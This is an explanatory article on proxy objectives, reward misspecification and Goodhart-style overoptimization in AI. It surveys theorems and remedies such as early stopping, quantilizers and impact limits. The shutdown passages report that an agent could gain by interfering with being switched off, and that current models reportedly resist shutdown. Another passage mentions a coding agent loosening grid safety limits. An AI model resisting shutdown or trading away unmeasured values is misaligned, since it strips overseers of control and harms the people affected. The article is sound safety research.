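A *tradeoff proxy* is an objective that is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute that true utility depends on. It may weight the attributes differently than true utility does, and it doesn't have to be a weighted sum.

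### The worst point on the frontier

The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states in which the agent can't raise one attribute without lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that if the set of feasible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less (their Theorem 6.1).

Suppose there are two attributes, a and b, whose squares can add up to at most 100, as in the recommender example. True utility is 2a + b. The frontier is the quarter circle from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The table shows the outcome of optimizing different proxies.

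| Proxy | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2a + b (true utility) | (8.94, 4.47) | 22.36 |
| a + b | (7.07, 7.07) | 21.21 |
| a + 2b | (4.47, 8.94) | 17.89 |
| a + 10b | (1.00, 9.95) | 11.94 |
| b + a³/1000 | (0, 10) | 10 |

Swapping the two weights loses the principal a fifth of the best possible utility. The worst point on the frontier, (0, 10), gives the principal a utility of 10, so no tradeoff proxy can lead to a worse outcome. With a weighted sum, a large enough weight on b makes the agent choose a point close to (0, 10), but never that exact point, because near it the agent can gain some a while giving up almost no b. The last proxy in the table does make the agent choose (0, 10). It always increases with a, but so slowly when a is near zero that giving up b to get a never raises the proxy's value.

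One direction of the proof is short. A tradeoff proxy can't have its maximum at a state off the frontier, because another state would have at least as much of every attribute, more of at least one, and therefore a higher proxy value. So some optimizer ends up at a frontier point, and if the proxy is η-catastrophic, true utility at that point must be η or less.

For the other direction, Cross and colleagues take any frontier point and construct a tradeoff proxy whose only maximum is there:

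1. Consider all the points with at least as much of every attribute as the chosen point. None of them is feasible except the chosen point itself, since it is on the frontier.
2. There is therefore a gap between the feasible set and the rest of these points. It may be very narrow close to the chosen point.
3. Draw a surface through the chosen point that stays inside the gap. With two attributes, it is a curve shaped roughly like an L with its corner at the chosen point. Build the surface so that no point on it has more of one attribute than another point without having less of something else.
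4. Make this surface one level of the proxy, so that the agent is indifferent among all the points on it. Copies of the surface, shifted up and down along the diagonal, supply the other levels.

Every other feasible state then scores lower on the proxy than the chosen point. The method works for every point on the frontier, including the one the principal likes least.

### Is leaving something out worse than weighing it wrongly?

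On the quarter circle, a subset proxy that mentions only b also leads to (0, 10), so omitting a does no more harm than the worst way of including it.

The same is true in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model whenever the feasible set is bounded. An agent with a subset proxy has used the whole budget when it reaches its final state, since otherwise it could raise the proxy further. Any state with at least as much of everything and more of something would exceed the budget, so the final state is on the frontier. By Theorem 6.1, some tradeoff proxy then leads to a true utility just as low. If the compactness condition holds and the floors are low enough, complete proxies can therefore push true utility below any level too.

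But only some of them do, whereas Theorem 2 covers every subset proxy. The two-attribute example shows how much even a small weight on beauty (y) can help. Here the floor for beauty is −100 and the proxy is x + wy.

| Weight on beauty (w) | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 0.1 | (4.18, 0.86) | 5.05 |
| 0.01 | (4.31, −2.34) | 1.97 |
| 0.001 | (4.32, −5.65) | −1.32 |
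| 0 | (4.32, −100) | −95.68 |

The agent stops cutting beauty when the swap rate of 2ʸ⁻ˣ falls to w, which eventually happens for any positive w. With a weight of 0.01, true utility would be 1.97 even if the floor were −1,000,000. At small weights, making the weight ten times smaller lowers true utility by a little over three units, while dropping beauty from the proxy lowers it as far as the floor allows.

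This protection comes from the constant weight. Suppose the proxy is x + 0.001 × 4ʸ, which always increases with beauty. As beauty falls, the proxy's reward for beauty shrinks faster than the budget beauty uses, so the agent never has a reason to stop reducing it. The agent ends at (4.32, −100), the same point it would reach if the proxy omitted beauty. Mentioning an attribute therefore protects it only if the proxy still gives it enough weight when little of it is left.

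A complete proxy can also do worse than an incomplete one. In the joint production example, the proxy x leads the agent to choose action A, which raises both attributes, and true utility reaches its maximum of 18. If a designer adds y to the proxy with a weight of 6, a unit of B, which raises only y, adds 6 to the proxy, while a unit of A adds only 5.8. The agent switches to B, and true utility falls to 10.

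### When can a complete proxy reach the worst possible state?

Cross and colleagues' Corollary 6.1 covers when a tradeoff proxy can be catastrophic. The feasible region must contain a state that is not comparable with any other, meaning that every other state has more of some attribute and less of another. If such a state exists, then for some true utility function and some tradeoff proxy, it is the worst feasible state by true utility and the best by the proxy.

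They illustrate this with a rhombus that has such points at its top left and bottom right, and describe such regions as possible but "not terribly natural". A simpler case is an agent that must divide exactly 10 units between a and b. Every division is incomparable with every other. If true utility is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, the agent chooses (0, 10), which has the lowest true utility of any division. With the same two functions on the quarter circle, the principal loses only a fifth of the best possible utility.

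If the agent could also throw units away, (0, 10) would no longer be the worst feasible state, because (0, 0) would be possible and worse. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state with every attribute at its floor has the least of everything, so a tradeoff proxy can never lead to the worst feasible state unless that is the only feasible state. This guarantee is weak, because (0, 10) may be nearly as bad as (0, 0) for a principal who cares mostly about a.

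At the other extreme, some regions make every tradeoff proxy safe. If a and b have separate budgets of 5 each, the frontier is the single point (5, 5), and every tradeoff proxy is maximized there. A subset proxy on the same region may leave the omitted attribute at any feasible value. Listing every attribute therefore helps most when attributes don't compete, while the theorems about subset proxies assume that they do.

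### Proxies that are right almost everywhere

A designer might instead test whether the agent's values match human values across many situations, without dividing value into attributes. Cross and colleagues study two versions of this test.

In the first, the world has finitely many states, each with a human value between 0 and 1, and the agent may rate a certain fraction of them wrongly. If people don't consider any state perfect (a value of 1), a single wrong rating is enough for catastrophe. In the railway example, suppose the agent agrees with people about the three safe settings of the switches but rates the crash at 1 instead of 0. A Boltzmann optimizer that starts with equal probabilities has an expected human value of 0.50. This falls to 0.26 when k is 10 and to 0.006 when k is 50. With 20 switches, one mistake among over a million settings would still be enough.

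The more states people rate as perfect, the more states a proxy has to be wrong about to be catastrophic. If people rate 1,000 states as perfect, and don't rate all the others the same, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about at least 1,001 states. It has to rate every perfect state lower than people do, since otherwise some optimizer would choose one of them, and it has to rate a worst state higher than people do. This holds only if the agent's ratings can't exceed the top of the scale.

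In the second version, states vary continuously within a bounded space, and value functions are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The researchers guarantee that the agent's rating of a randomly sampled state is very unlikely to be off by more than some tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that some proxy meets this guarantee and is still catastrophic, however small the tolerance and the permitted probability of exceeding it (Theorem 5.1).

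They construct one by adding a thin spike. Suppose states are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the true value of state x is x, so the worst state is 0. The tolerance is 0.1 and the permitted error rate is 1%. Outside the spikes, the proxy follows x but stays between 0.05 and 0.95. Within 0.003 of the worst state, it climbs steeply to 1. A second spike, at 0.5, drops to 0 so that the proxy also covers the full range. Together the spikes take up 0.9% of the line, and elsewhere the proxy is off by at most 0.05, so it passes. But the proxy reaches its maximum only at state 0, so maximizing it always leads to the worst state. Narrower spikes would pass a stricter test.

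*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020), which concerns agents that learn from a fixed set of data, gives a bound that shows why such a small region matters. The loss from maximizing a proxy is at most the sum of two terms. The first is small if there is at least one near-optimal option that the proxy doesn't badly underrate. The second is the proxy's largest overestimate anywhere, however rare. At the tip of the spike, the overestimate is 1, the whole range of the scale. If the proxy were within 0.1 of the true value at every state, the loss would be at most 0.2. But random tests can't establish that the proxy is this accurate everywhere unless the researchers also know how sharply it can change.

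Cross and colleagues concede that their construction is "not particularly natural", and a one-dimensional spike 0.003 wide looks contrived. In worlds with more dimensions, the region can be much wider. With ten dimensions that each run from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.1 takes up only about one part in four billion of the space. An agent could overrate everything in that ball, and random sampling would almost never land there.

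Knowing the attributes would rule out the spike on the line. If x is the only attribute, any proxy that increases with x has its maximum at x = 1, the best state. A complete list of attributes therefore guarantees that the agent ends up somewhere on the frontier, which random testing does not.

### How much information does a safe objective need?

Marklund and colleagues' model has no attributes, so it doesn't assume that more of an attribute is better. It has *outcomes*, each a whole course of events, and *policies*, or ways of acting. The environment determines how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. The agent knows the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Its objective is *consequentialist*, meaning that it depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brings it about.

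The bound described earlier is D ÷ p bits, where D is how far the safety threshold is above the primordial value and p measures how attainable outcomes are. Any fixed-length message from which an agent could construct the objective must also be at least this long, whether it is computer code or a set of human judgements.

They explain the bound with a toy case. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, with a reward of 1, the rest have a reward of 0, and 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes. An agent that picks a policy at random then gets an expected reward of 0.9, which is the contemporary value. An agent that maximizes an arbitrary objective gets, in effect, a random attainable outcome, so the primordial value is 0.01.

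Now suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer doesn't know which ones are. The bound follows in a few steps:

1. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, and let chance decide which group is attainable.
2. The agent brings about whichever outcome its objective ranks highest in that group.
3. The designer has to write the objective without knowing the group. To reach an expected reward of 0.5, the top-ranked outcome has to be safe in half of the groups on average.
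4. Without any information from the designer, it would be safe in 1% of them. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group.
5. Information about one group is useless for the others, so the total is at least 2.33 million bits.

The designer would need 6.64 bits per group, enough to pick one item out of a hundred, to make the top-ranked outcome safe in every group. In general, when safe outcomes are very rare, D is roughly the threshold times the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome. Marklund and colleagues describe 1/p as the length of a contingency plan, because the designer has to keep naming safe outcomes until one turns out to be attainable.

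The size of the bound depends mostly on p. Making safe outcomes ten million times rarer, from one in a hundred to one in a billion, would raise D only from 2.33 to about 14 bits, a factor of six. If outcomes were ten million times less attainable, the requirement would be ten million times as large.

The general theorem is somewhat weaker than the toy case because it adds half a standard deviation of the reward to the primordial value. Here, that would raise the value from 0.01 to about 0.06 and lower D to 1.08 bits.

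### Does the bound survive generalization?

Step 5 assumes that rewards are independent, but real preferences are far from independent. The second version of the theorem lets the agent generalize within groups of outcomes that share the same reward. In that version, p becomes the chance that the agent can reach the most attainable group.

Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely changes the requirement. They consider an environment without randomness and suppose that outcomes in the same group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group is then no more attainable than any one of its members, so p stays at one in a million.

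The bound depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose instead that each group contains a million outcomes, and that each outcome has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent then has a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one outcome in a given group, and the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to less than 4. Four bits might still not be enough, but the theorem would no longer show that specifying a safe objective is hard.

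The truth presumably lies between these extremes, and it depends on how broad the categories of human preference are. "The power grid keeps working" is true of a vast number of detailed histories, and a capable agent could almost always bring about one of them. If people's values consisted mostly of such broad categories, p would be close to 1. But histories that look alike on the designer's measures can differ greatly in value, as in the example of the coding agent that loosens a grid's safety limits. Marklund and colleagues note that a designer can usually correct any particular failure after identifying it, but there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

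The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what is attainable, so an agent learns nothing about what the designer wants by studying its environment. Real environments contain people, their writings and the things they have built, all of which are evidence about their preferences.

### How likely is a bad proxy?

The three models differ in what they assume and in how many proxies they condemn.

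| | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Cross and colleagues (tradeoff proxies) | Marklund and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the proxy | Omits attributes | Weighs attributes wrongly | Has too little information |
| More of each attribute is better | Yes | Yes | No attributes |
| Limits on the world | Shared budget, low floors | Bounded feasible set | Rewards from −1 to 1, independent across outcomes or groups |
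| Which proxies fail | Every subset proxy | At least one, if the frontier has a bad point | All with too few bits, on average |

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that bad proxies exist, and that training may be unlikely to produce them. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. Calculating the probability of catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. An obvious candidate is a distribution that favors simple functions, and they cite evidence that machine learning has this bias. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and the choice of language can make the probability of any given function as high or low as one likes.

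In the quarter circle example, a proxy that leads to the worst case exists, but training may be unlikely to produce it. Suppose training produces a weighted sum of a and b, with every direction of the weights, from all on a to all on b, equally likely. The average true utility is then 19.10, or 85% of the maximum, and true utility falls below 15 only 17% of the time. The worst case of 10 has probability zero. A different distribution over the weights would give different figures, and Theorem 6.1 gives no reason to prefer one distribution over another.

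Marklund and colleagues do assume a distribution over rewards and environments, so they can draw a conclusion about average performance. Their result is more alarming than an existence proof, but it is only as credible as its independence assumptions. Both groups also assume that the agent optimizes without limit. Cross and colleagues suggest designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the better actions instead of taking the best. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a suitably limited agent can beat the contemporary value with very little information about the true reward.

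## What if the optimizer stops short of the maximum?

The theorems describe an agent that gets arbitrarily close to the highest possible value of its proxy. Real optimizers usually stop earlier, either because they run out of time or computing power or because further gains are too small to notice. Whether stopping early protects the principal depends on when during optimization the damage happens.

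In the two-attribute example with no floor for beauty (y), happiness (x) can approach 4.32 but never reach it. The table shows the most beauty the budget still allows if the agent stops once happiness is within a given tolerance of that limit.

| Tolerance | Happiness | Most beauty possible | Best true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.1 | 4.22 | 0.42 | 4.64 |
| 0.01 | 4.31 | −2.86 | 1.46 |
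| 0.001 | 4.32 | −6.17 | −1.85 |
| 0.0001 | 4.32 | −9.49 | −5.17 |

An agent that stops one unit short of the maximum can leave the principal with the best feasible state. Once the shortfall is 0.1 or less, each tenfold reduction in it lowers true utility by about 3.3 units. The budget left for beauty is roughly 14 times the shortfall, so a tenfold reduction cuts that budget to a tenth and lowers beauty by log₂ 10, or 3.32. Happiness rises far less. Reducing the shortfall from 0.01 to 0.001, for example, adds only 0.009 units.

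Nearly all the loss in true utility therefore comes with the last tiny gain in the proxy. For true utility to fall below −1,000, the agent would have to bring the proxy within about 10⁻³⁰³ of its limit. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers near 4.32 can't represent differences much smaller than 10⁻¹⁵, so an agent that used them to compute its proxy would detect no further gain once true utility had fallen to about −42.

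These figures are best cases. An agent that stops at 4.22 units of happiness has no reason to spend the remaining budget on beauty, and it could just as well stop with beauty at −50. A tolerance reduces how far the agent has to lower beauty, but it doesn't prevent it from lowering beauty further.

The benefit of stopping early also depends on the shape of the constraint. Neth's linear example has the constraint x + y ≤ 5, true utility x + 2y and the proxy x. If beauty has a floor of −100 in both examples, an exact maximizer ends with a true utility of −95.68 under the curved constraint and −95 under the linear one. If the agent stops 0.1 short of the maximum, the best true utility is 4.64 under the curved constraint but −94.9 under the linear one. Under the linear constraint, each additional unit of happiness lowers true utility by one unit, so the agent would have to stop almost 100 units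 short to leave the principal with 4.64.

### How soon does the harm arrive?

The model has no time scale, so the timing depends on the agent's route. In the two-attribute example, suppose two agents start at the best state, (3.32, 3.32), always use the whole budget, and never stop. One halves its distance from the proxy's limit every day, and the other is 1/t short of the limit on day t.

The first agent lowers true utility by about one unit a day, so it falls below −1,000 in less than three years. The second agent lowers it to −1.85 after 1,000 days and to only −11.8 after a million days, or about 2,700 years. Both agents satisfy the assumptions of the theorems, and both lower true utility without limit.

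### A small amount of optimization

Marklund and colleagues, whose bound on the information in a safe objective concerned agents that maximize fully, also prove a result about limited ones. They start from a baseline that picks at random among the best uninformed policies, meaning the ones that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment or the designer's preferences. The agent then chooses probabilities for the policies so as to maximize

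λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from the baseline).

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, and λ is the *optimization pressure*. When λ is zero, the agent follows the baseline. As λ rises, the agent shifts probability towards policies with a higher expected proxy reward, as the Boltzmann optimizer does.

Marklund and colleagues call their Theorem 3 "Goldilocks' Law". However few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit, combined with some positive λ, lets the agent beat the contemporary value. The theorem requires a positive chance that the best uninformed policies, which look equally good in advance, turn out to differ in the true environment.

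The proof constructs such a proxy by adding random noise to a small multiple of the true reward. The smaller the multiple, the fewer bits the proxy carries. At zero pressure, true performance rises with λ at a rate equal to that multiple times the average variance in true performance among the baseline policies. The condition makes this variance positive, so a small enough amount of pressure must improve true performance.

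The gain can be much smaller than the loss from optimizing too hard. In a version of the earlier toy case, the agent can bring about any of 100 outcomes, only one of which is safe. Ninety percent of the available policies lead to the safe outcome, and the other 10% are spread evenly over the rest. The proxy is the true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Optimization pressure (λ) | Chance of the safe outcome |
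|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | about 92% |
| 1 | about 91% |
| No limit | about 8% |

The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but it doesn't give the designer a way to find them. It also assumes noise that is unrelated to the true reward, while the error in a subset proxy is systematic. Whether a little pressure helps depends on whether the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated across the baseline. In the railway example, where the agent wrongly rates the crash highest, the correlation is slightly negative, so even a little pressure lowers expected human value, from 0.50 at k = 0 to 0.49 at k = 1.

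The condition also fails if one uninformed policy is better than all the others. For example, if doing nothing is the single best choice in advance, the baseline always does nothing. The penalty for doing anything else is then infinite, so no amount of pressure changes the agent's behaviour.

Developers already limit optimization in similar ways. Marklund and colleagues mention training that keeps a language model close to its pretrained version, and early stopping, in which the agent learns from its environment for only a limited time. They warn that both methods also limit how much value the system can produce.

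### A rule for early stopping

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) derives a rule for when to stop optimizing. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so the proxy and the true reward each point in a fixed direction. The possible policies form a shape with flat faces. An optimizer moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides along it. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90°, true reward rises until the optimizer hits a face, but may fall once it starts to slide.

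The designer has to supply θ, an upper bound on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction. The optimizer stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is 30°, for example, it stops when a step gains less than half as much as a step of the same length in the proxy's direction. A step that gains exactly half is 60° away from the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction could be another 30° away, or 90° from the step, so a step that turned any further from the proxy's direction could lower the true reward.

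The same reasoning works in the two-attribute example, because the proxy and true utility are both linear there. The angle between them is 45°, and sin 45° is 0.71. An agent that starts at (2, 2) and raises happiness as directly as possible uses up the budget at (4, 2). Going further would mean giving up four units of beauty for each unit of happiness, so the gain in happiness per unit of distance would drop from 1 to 0.24. That is below 0.71, so the agent stops. True utility has risen from 4 to 6, and going further would lower it.

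A designer who underestimates the angle may lose little or almost everything. With no floor and an assumed angle of 1°, the agent in this example stops with a true utility of 2.75. Under the linear constraint, with true utility x + 2y, the actual angle is 63°. An agent that starts at (2, 2) reaches the edge of the budget at (3, 2), where true utility is 7. A designer who assumed 50° would stop it there, but one who assumed 44° would not stop it at all, and with a floor of −100, true utility would fall to −95. Karwowski and colleagues' setting is closer to the linear example because it has flat faces. They warn that a bound that is too small can allow as large a drop as unrestricted optimization.

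Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent had to cross, with randomly generated rewards. The rule prevented every drop in true reward caused by overoptimization, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops the optimizer as soon as *any* candidate for the true reward within the angle could fall, even if most of the others would still rise. The researchers therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

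The designer also needs a way to estimate the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgements of the true reward, which may be expensive, or using the training data to estimate how accurate a learned proxy is. For a subset proxy, the designer needs some idea of how much the omitted attributes matter.

### Quantilizers

Another approach is to choose at random from the actions that score well on the proxy. Jessica Taylor developed this idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it. A *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero,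 its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that has any probability in the base distribution.

The guarantee holds because a quantilizer never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Suppose each action does some hidden amount of harm, possibly none. The quantilizer's expected harm is then at most 1/q times the base distribution's, whatever those amounts are. If people cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 100,000. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

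In the two-attribute example, suppose people usually choose a level of happiness between 2 and 4, with all levels equally likely, and spend the rest of the budget on beauty. But one time in 1,000, they cut beauty to −100.

| q | Chance of cutting beauty to −100 | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 6.32 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 5.21 |
| 0.01 | 10% | −4.14 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −95.68 |

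The rare mistake gives the highest happiness, so the quantilizer always keeps it among its options and makes it 1/q times as likely. Without that mistake, true utility could never fall below 6, however small q was, because the quantilizer only does things that people sometimes do. A quantilizer's safety therefore depends on how bad the worst actions in its base distribution are and how rare they are. In this example, quantilizing helps little because people already balance the two attributes fairly well. With q = 0.75, it raises expected true utility by less than 0.1 compared with imitation, and the smaller values of q in the table all lower it.

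A quantilizer does much better than a maximizer in Cross and colleagues' construction, where a spike 0.003 wide leads the maximizer to a true value of 0. If the base distribution is uniform, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 lands in the spike at most 3% of the time, and its expected true value is at least 0.92. Cross and colleagues recommend developing such designs partly because they might be easier to redirect after people discover a mistake in the objective. But the protection depends on keeping q fixed. If a designer keeps lowering q towards zero in this example, the quantilizer meets Cross and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, and a catastrophic proxy also leads it to catastrophe.

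Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when the guarantee holds. He splits true performance into the proxy and an *implicit reward*, which covers everything the proxy omits. If the implicit reward is never positive and averages at least −k in people's demonstrations, a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. A similar guarantee holds if the implicit reward can be positive but has an upper limit. In the two-attribute example, the implicit reward is beauty, which can't exceed 4.32, so a guarantee exists even with no lower limit on beauty.

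A quantilizer's guarantee may be weak. If average beauty in the demonstrations is 3, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could still lower it to −8.9. If the implicit reward has no upper limit, there is no guarantee, because a few extremely good demonstrations can offset very bad ones in the average. Carey proves that only exact imitation is then safe in the worst case.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the agent that maximized this reward fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizing agent on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that his quantilizers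 had to learn from a limited sample of demonstrations, and could only approximate the behaviour that the theory assumes.

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, where they make a sequence of decisions. If a disaster needs ten particular steps in a row, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses each step separately, the disaster can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing over whole plans would avoid this, but it requires a base distribution over whole plans. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a researcher's reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter.

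An agent that aims for a good enough score has a different weakness: it might reach that score by building a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if its base distribution assigns very low probability to handing decisions to a maximizer. This makes the quantilizer's safety depend even more on the choice of base distribution.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes "chill optimization", a policy that requires less knowledge than methods that use an angle or a base distribution. The principal gives the agent the best available proxy, watches whether true utility is rising or falling, and stops the agent if true utility falls. The principal can then look for a better proxy and start again. The principal doesn't have to measure true utility or know every attribute, as long as they have a general sense of whether things are improving.

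The policy doesn't guarantee an improvement, because true utility may fall from the start and stopping doesn't undo the loss. On one of the earlier routes from (3, 3), the agent first cuts beauty to zero and then raises happiness. If the principal stops the agent right after the cut, true utility is 3, less than the 4.25 they would get by letting it finish. They could do better only if they were able to restore the beauty.

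It may also be hard to tell that true utility is falling, because the agent is most likely to cut the attributes that are hardest to measure, and the effects may appear late. The same delay is much more dangerous with a faster optimizer. Suppose the principal notices the fall 30 days after the peak. If the agent halves its distance from the proxy's limit every day, true utility has dropped to −21.9 by then. If the agent is instead 1/t short of the limit on day t, true utility is still 3.16.

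Even a principal who sees true utility fall may not know why. A natural disaster or a hostile third party could be causing the fall while the agent is making things better, and stopping the agent would then make matters worse. Good luck elsewhere could also hide damage the agent is doing. The principal needs to know how things would have gone without the agent, which is harder to judge than whether they are getting better or worse.

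Neth finds the policy plausible for governments, which can drop a target when it starts to do harm, though legal or institutional obligations may prevent this. With an AI system, the principal also has to be able to switch it off. In the two-attribute example, stopping the agent at the best state leaves it a full unit of happiness below the limit of 4.32. In the model, the agent can't interfere with the decision to stop, but an agent that could would score higher by doing so. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, but notes that it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting AI systems to accept being switched off is probably more tractable than constructing an optimal proxy for every state.

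## Do the remedies in the original paper work?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the agent leave alone any attributes the proxy omits, that the principal keep replacing the proxy, or both. They keep the compactness condition and also assume that utility is concave and cost is convex, so marginal utility never rises and marginal cost never falls. The two-attribute and recommender examples both fit these extra assumptions.

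### Holding unmentioned attributes constant

*Impact minimization* means limiting how much an agent changes its environment. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, the agent has to keep every unmentioned attribute at exactly its starting value. The proxy is the true utility function with those starting values filled in. By Proposition 2, the proxy then equals true utility in every state the agent can reach, so raising the proxy raises true utility by the same amount. The proof is a single substitution, and a NeurIPS reviewer called the proposition "more a definition than a theorem".

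In the two-attribute example, the restriction works well. An agent that starts at (2, 2) and must keep beauty at 2 can raise happiness to 4, for a true utility of 6. An agent that starts at (3, 3) under the same restriction reaches (3.58, 3), for a true utility of 6.58. Without the restriction, both starting points would lead to a true utility of 4.25.

In the recommender example, the result depends on whether there is spare budget. From (1, 1, 5, 5), the system reaches the best feasible state and has to stop there. From (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, so the system can't improve anything. True utility stays at 16 because the restriction blocks trades that would raise it as well as trades that would lower it.

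The proxy must also weight the mentioned attributes correctly. Suppose the designers start at (5, 5, 5, 5) and give engagement quality ten times the weight of ad revenue. With diversity and well-being fixed, the system moves to (0.70, 7.04, 5, 5), and true utility falls from 20 to 17.74.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Another reviewer objected that doing so might be a bad idea even if it were possible. If the environment contains a growing tree and the proxy doesn't mention its height, the agent has to keep cutting the tree back to keep its height constant. The reviewer concluded that the remedy applies only where the agent is the sole source of change, and later wrote that the authors' reply had not addressed this concern.

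The two-attribute example illustrates the objection if y is the height of a tree. The agent starts at (2, 2), and the tree would grow to 3 if left alone. An agent that holds y at 2 ends with a true utility of 6, while one that lets the tree grow can still raise x to 3.58, for a true utility of 6.58.

The same thing happens when the agent's own work has good side effects. In the joint production example, each unit of effort on action A raises x by 1 and y by 0.8. An agent that has to keep y at zero can't use A by itself, so if it has only A and B it does nothing, and true utility is 0 instead of 18. If it also has action C, which raises x by 1.1 and lowers y by 2, it puts about 7.1 units of effort into A and 2.9 into C, using the harm C does to y to cancel the benefit from A. True utility is then 10.29, which is still much better than the −9 an unrestricted agent would reach.

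One remedy is to compare the world with how it would have been without the agent, instead of how it was at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2017 proposal of this kind by Armstrong and Levinstein. An agent that follows this rule leaves the growing tree alone, which may be good or bad depending on how the world would have changed without the agent. If the tree would have grown to 4.2, there would be room for only 0.70 units of x, and true utility would be 4.90, lower than if the agent had kept cutting.

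Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give three reasons to expect the world without the agent to suit people fairly well. People have already improved it, they will go on improving it, and they evolved to want things it provides, such as oxygen. The paper uses that world as a baseline for judging an agent's performance, not as an instruction to the agent, but the same reasons make it a more sensible reference point than a frozen starting state. The reasons are weaker where things are getting worse, which is often why someone wants an agent's help.

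Other methods penalize change instead of forbidding it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the penalty during use so that the long-run rate of observed bad outcomes stays within a chosen limit.

### Replacing the proxy at intervals

In the interactive version of the model, the principal checks on the agent at regular intervals. At each check, the principal sees every state so far and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. The agent always complies.

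This isn't enough by itself. By Proposition 3, the best result the principal can guarantee is a gain of zero, by switching the agent off at once. In the model, the agent must raise the proxy but is free to waste resources. It could raise x at a rate of 0.01 while cutting y at a rate of 100, so that by the time x has risen by 0.0001, y has fallen by 1. A speed limit wouldn't fix this, because a slow agent can waste resources too, and true utility would still fall from the first moment.

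Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is *efficient*. An efficient agent never reaches a state if another feasible state has at least as high a proxy value, changes some attribute less, and changes no attribute more. An efficient recommender system uses any spare budget first. It may then cut diversity, but only to increase ad revenue or engagement quality. If the designers never change the proxy, an efficient system still ends at 14.14.

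The principal also has to choose carefully which attributes to mention. In Theorem 3, these are the ones with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most true utility gained per unit of resources, and the proxy is the true utility function with the other attributes fixed at their current values. Within some distance of the current state, every efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility.

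The proof compares an estimated gain in true utility with the error in that estimate. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the sensitivity of ad revenue is 0.5 and that of diversity is 0.071, so moving one unit of budget from diversity to ad revenue should raise true utility by about 0.429. The estimate is inexact because the sensitivities change as the budget moves.

| Budget moved | Estimated gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
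| 1 | 0.429 | 0.342 |
| 0.1 | 0.0429 | 0.0417 |
| 0.01 | 0.00429 | 0.00427 |

Making the move ten times smaller shrinks the estimated gain by a factor of ten but the error by a factor of roughly a hundred, so for a small enough move, the error can't cancel the gain. One NeurIPS reviewer compared the theorem to a step of gradient descent (the standard method of improving a function by small steps in the steepest direction) with only the largest components kept.

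The published proof tacitly assumes that no mentioned attribute falls, but an efficient agent might, for example, cut ad revenue to raise engagement quality. The theorem still holds, because an efficient agent does this only to move resources to a more sensitive attribute, which helps the principal.

The theorem doesn't include a limit on the safe region, but we can work one out from the assumptions about U and C. Because U is concave, the true gain is at least as large as an estimate based on the slopes at the *new* state. With a convex cost function, that estimate can't be negative if, in the new state, every attribute the agent has raised is still at least as sensitive as every attribute it has cut, and the agent is using at least as much of the budget as before. The principal is then no worse off than at the start, so the principal should change the proxy when the sensitivities meet.

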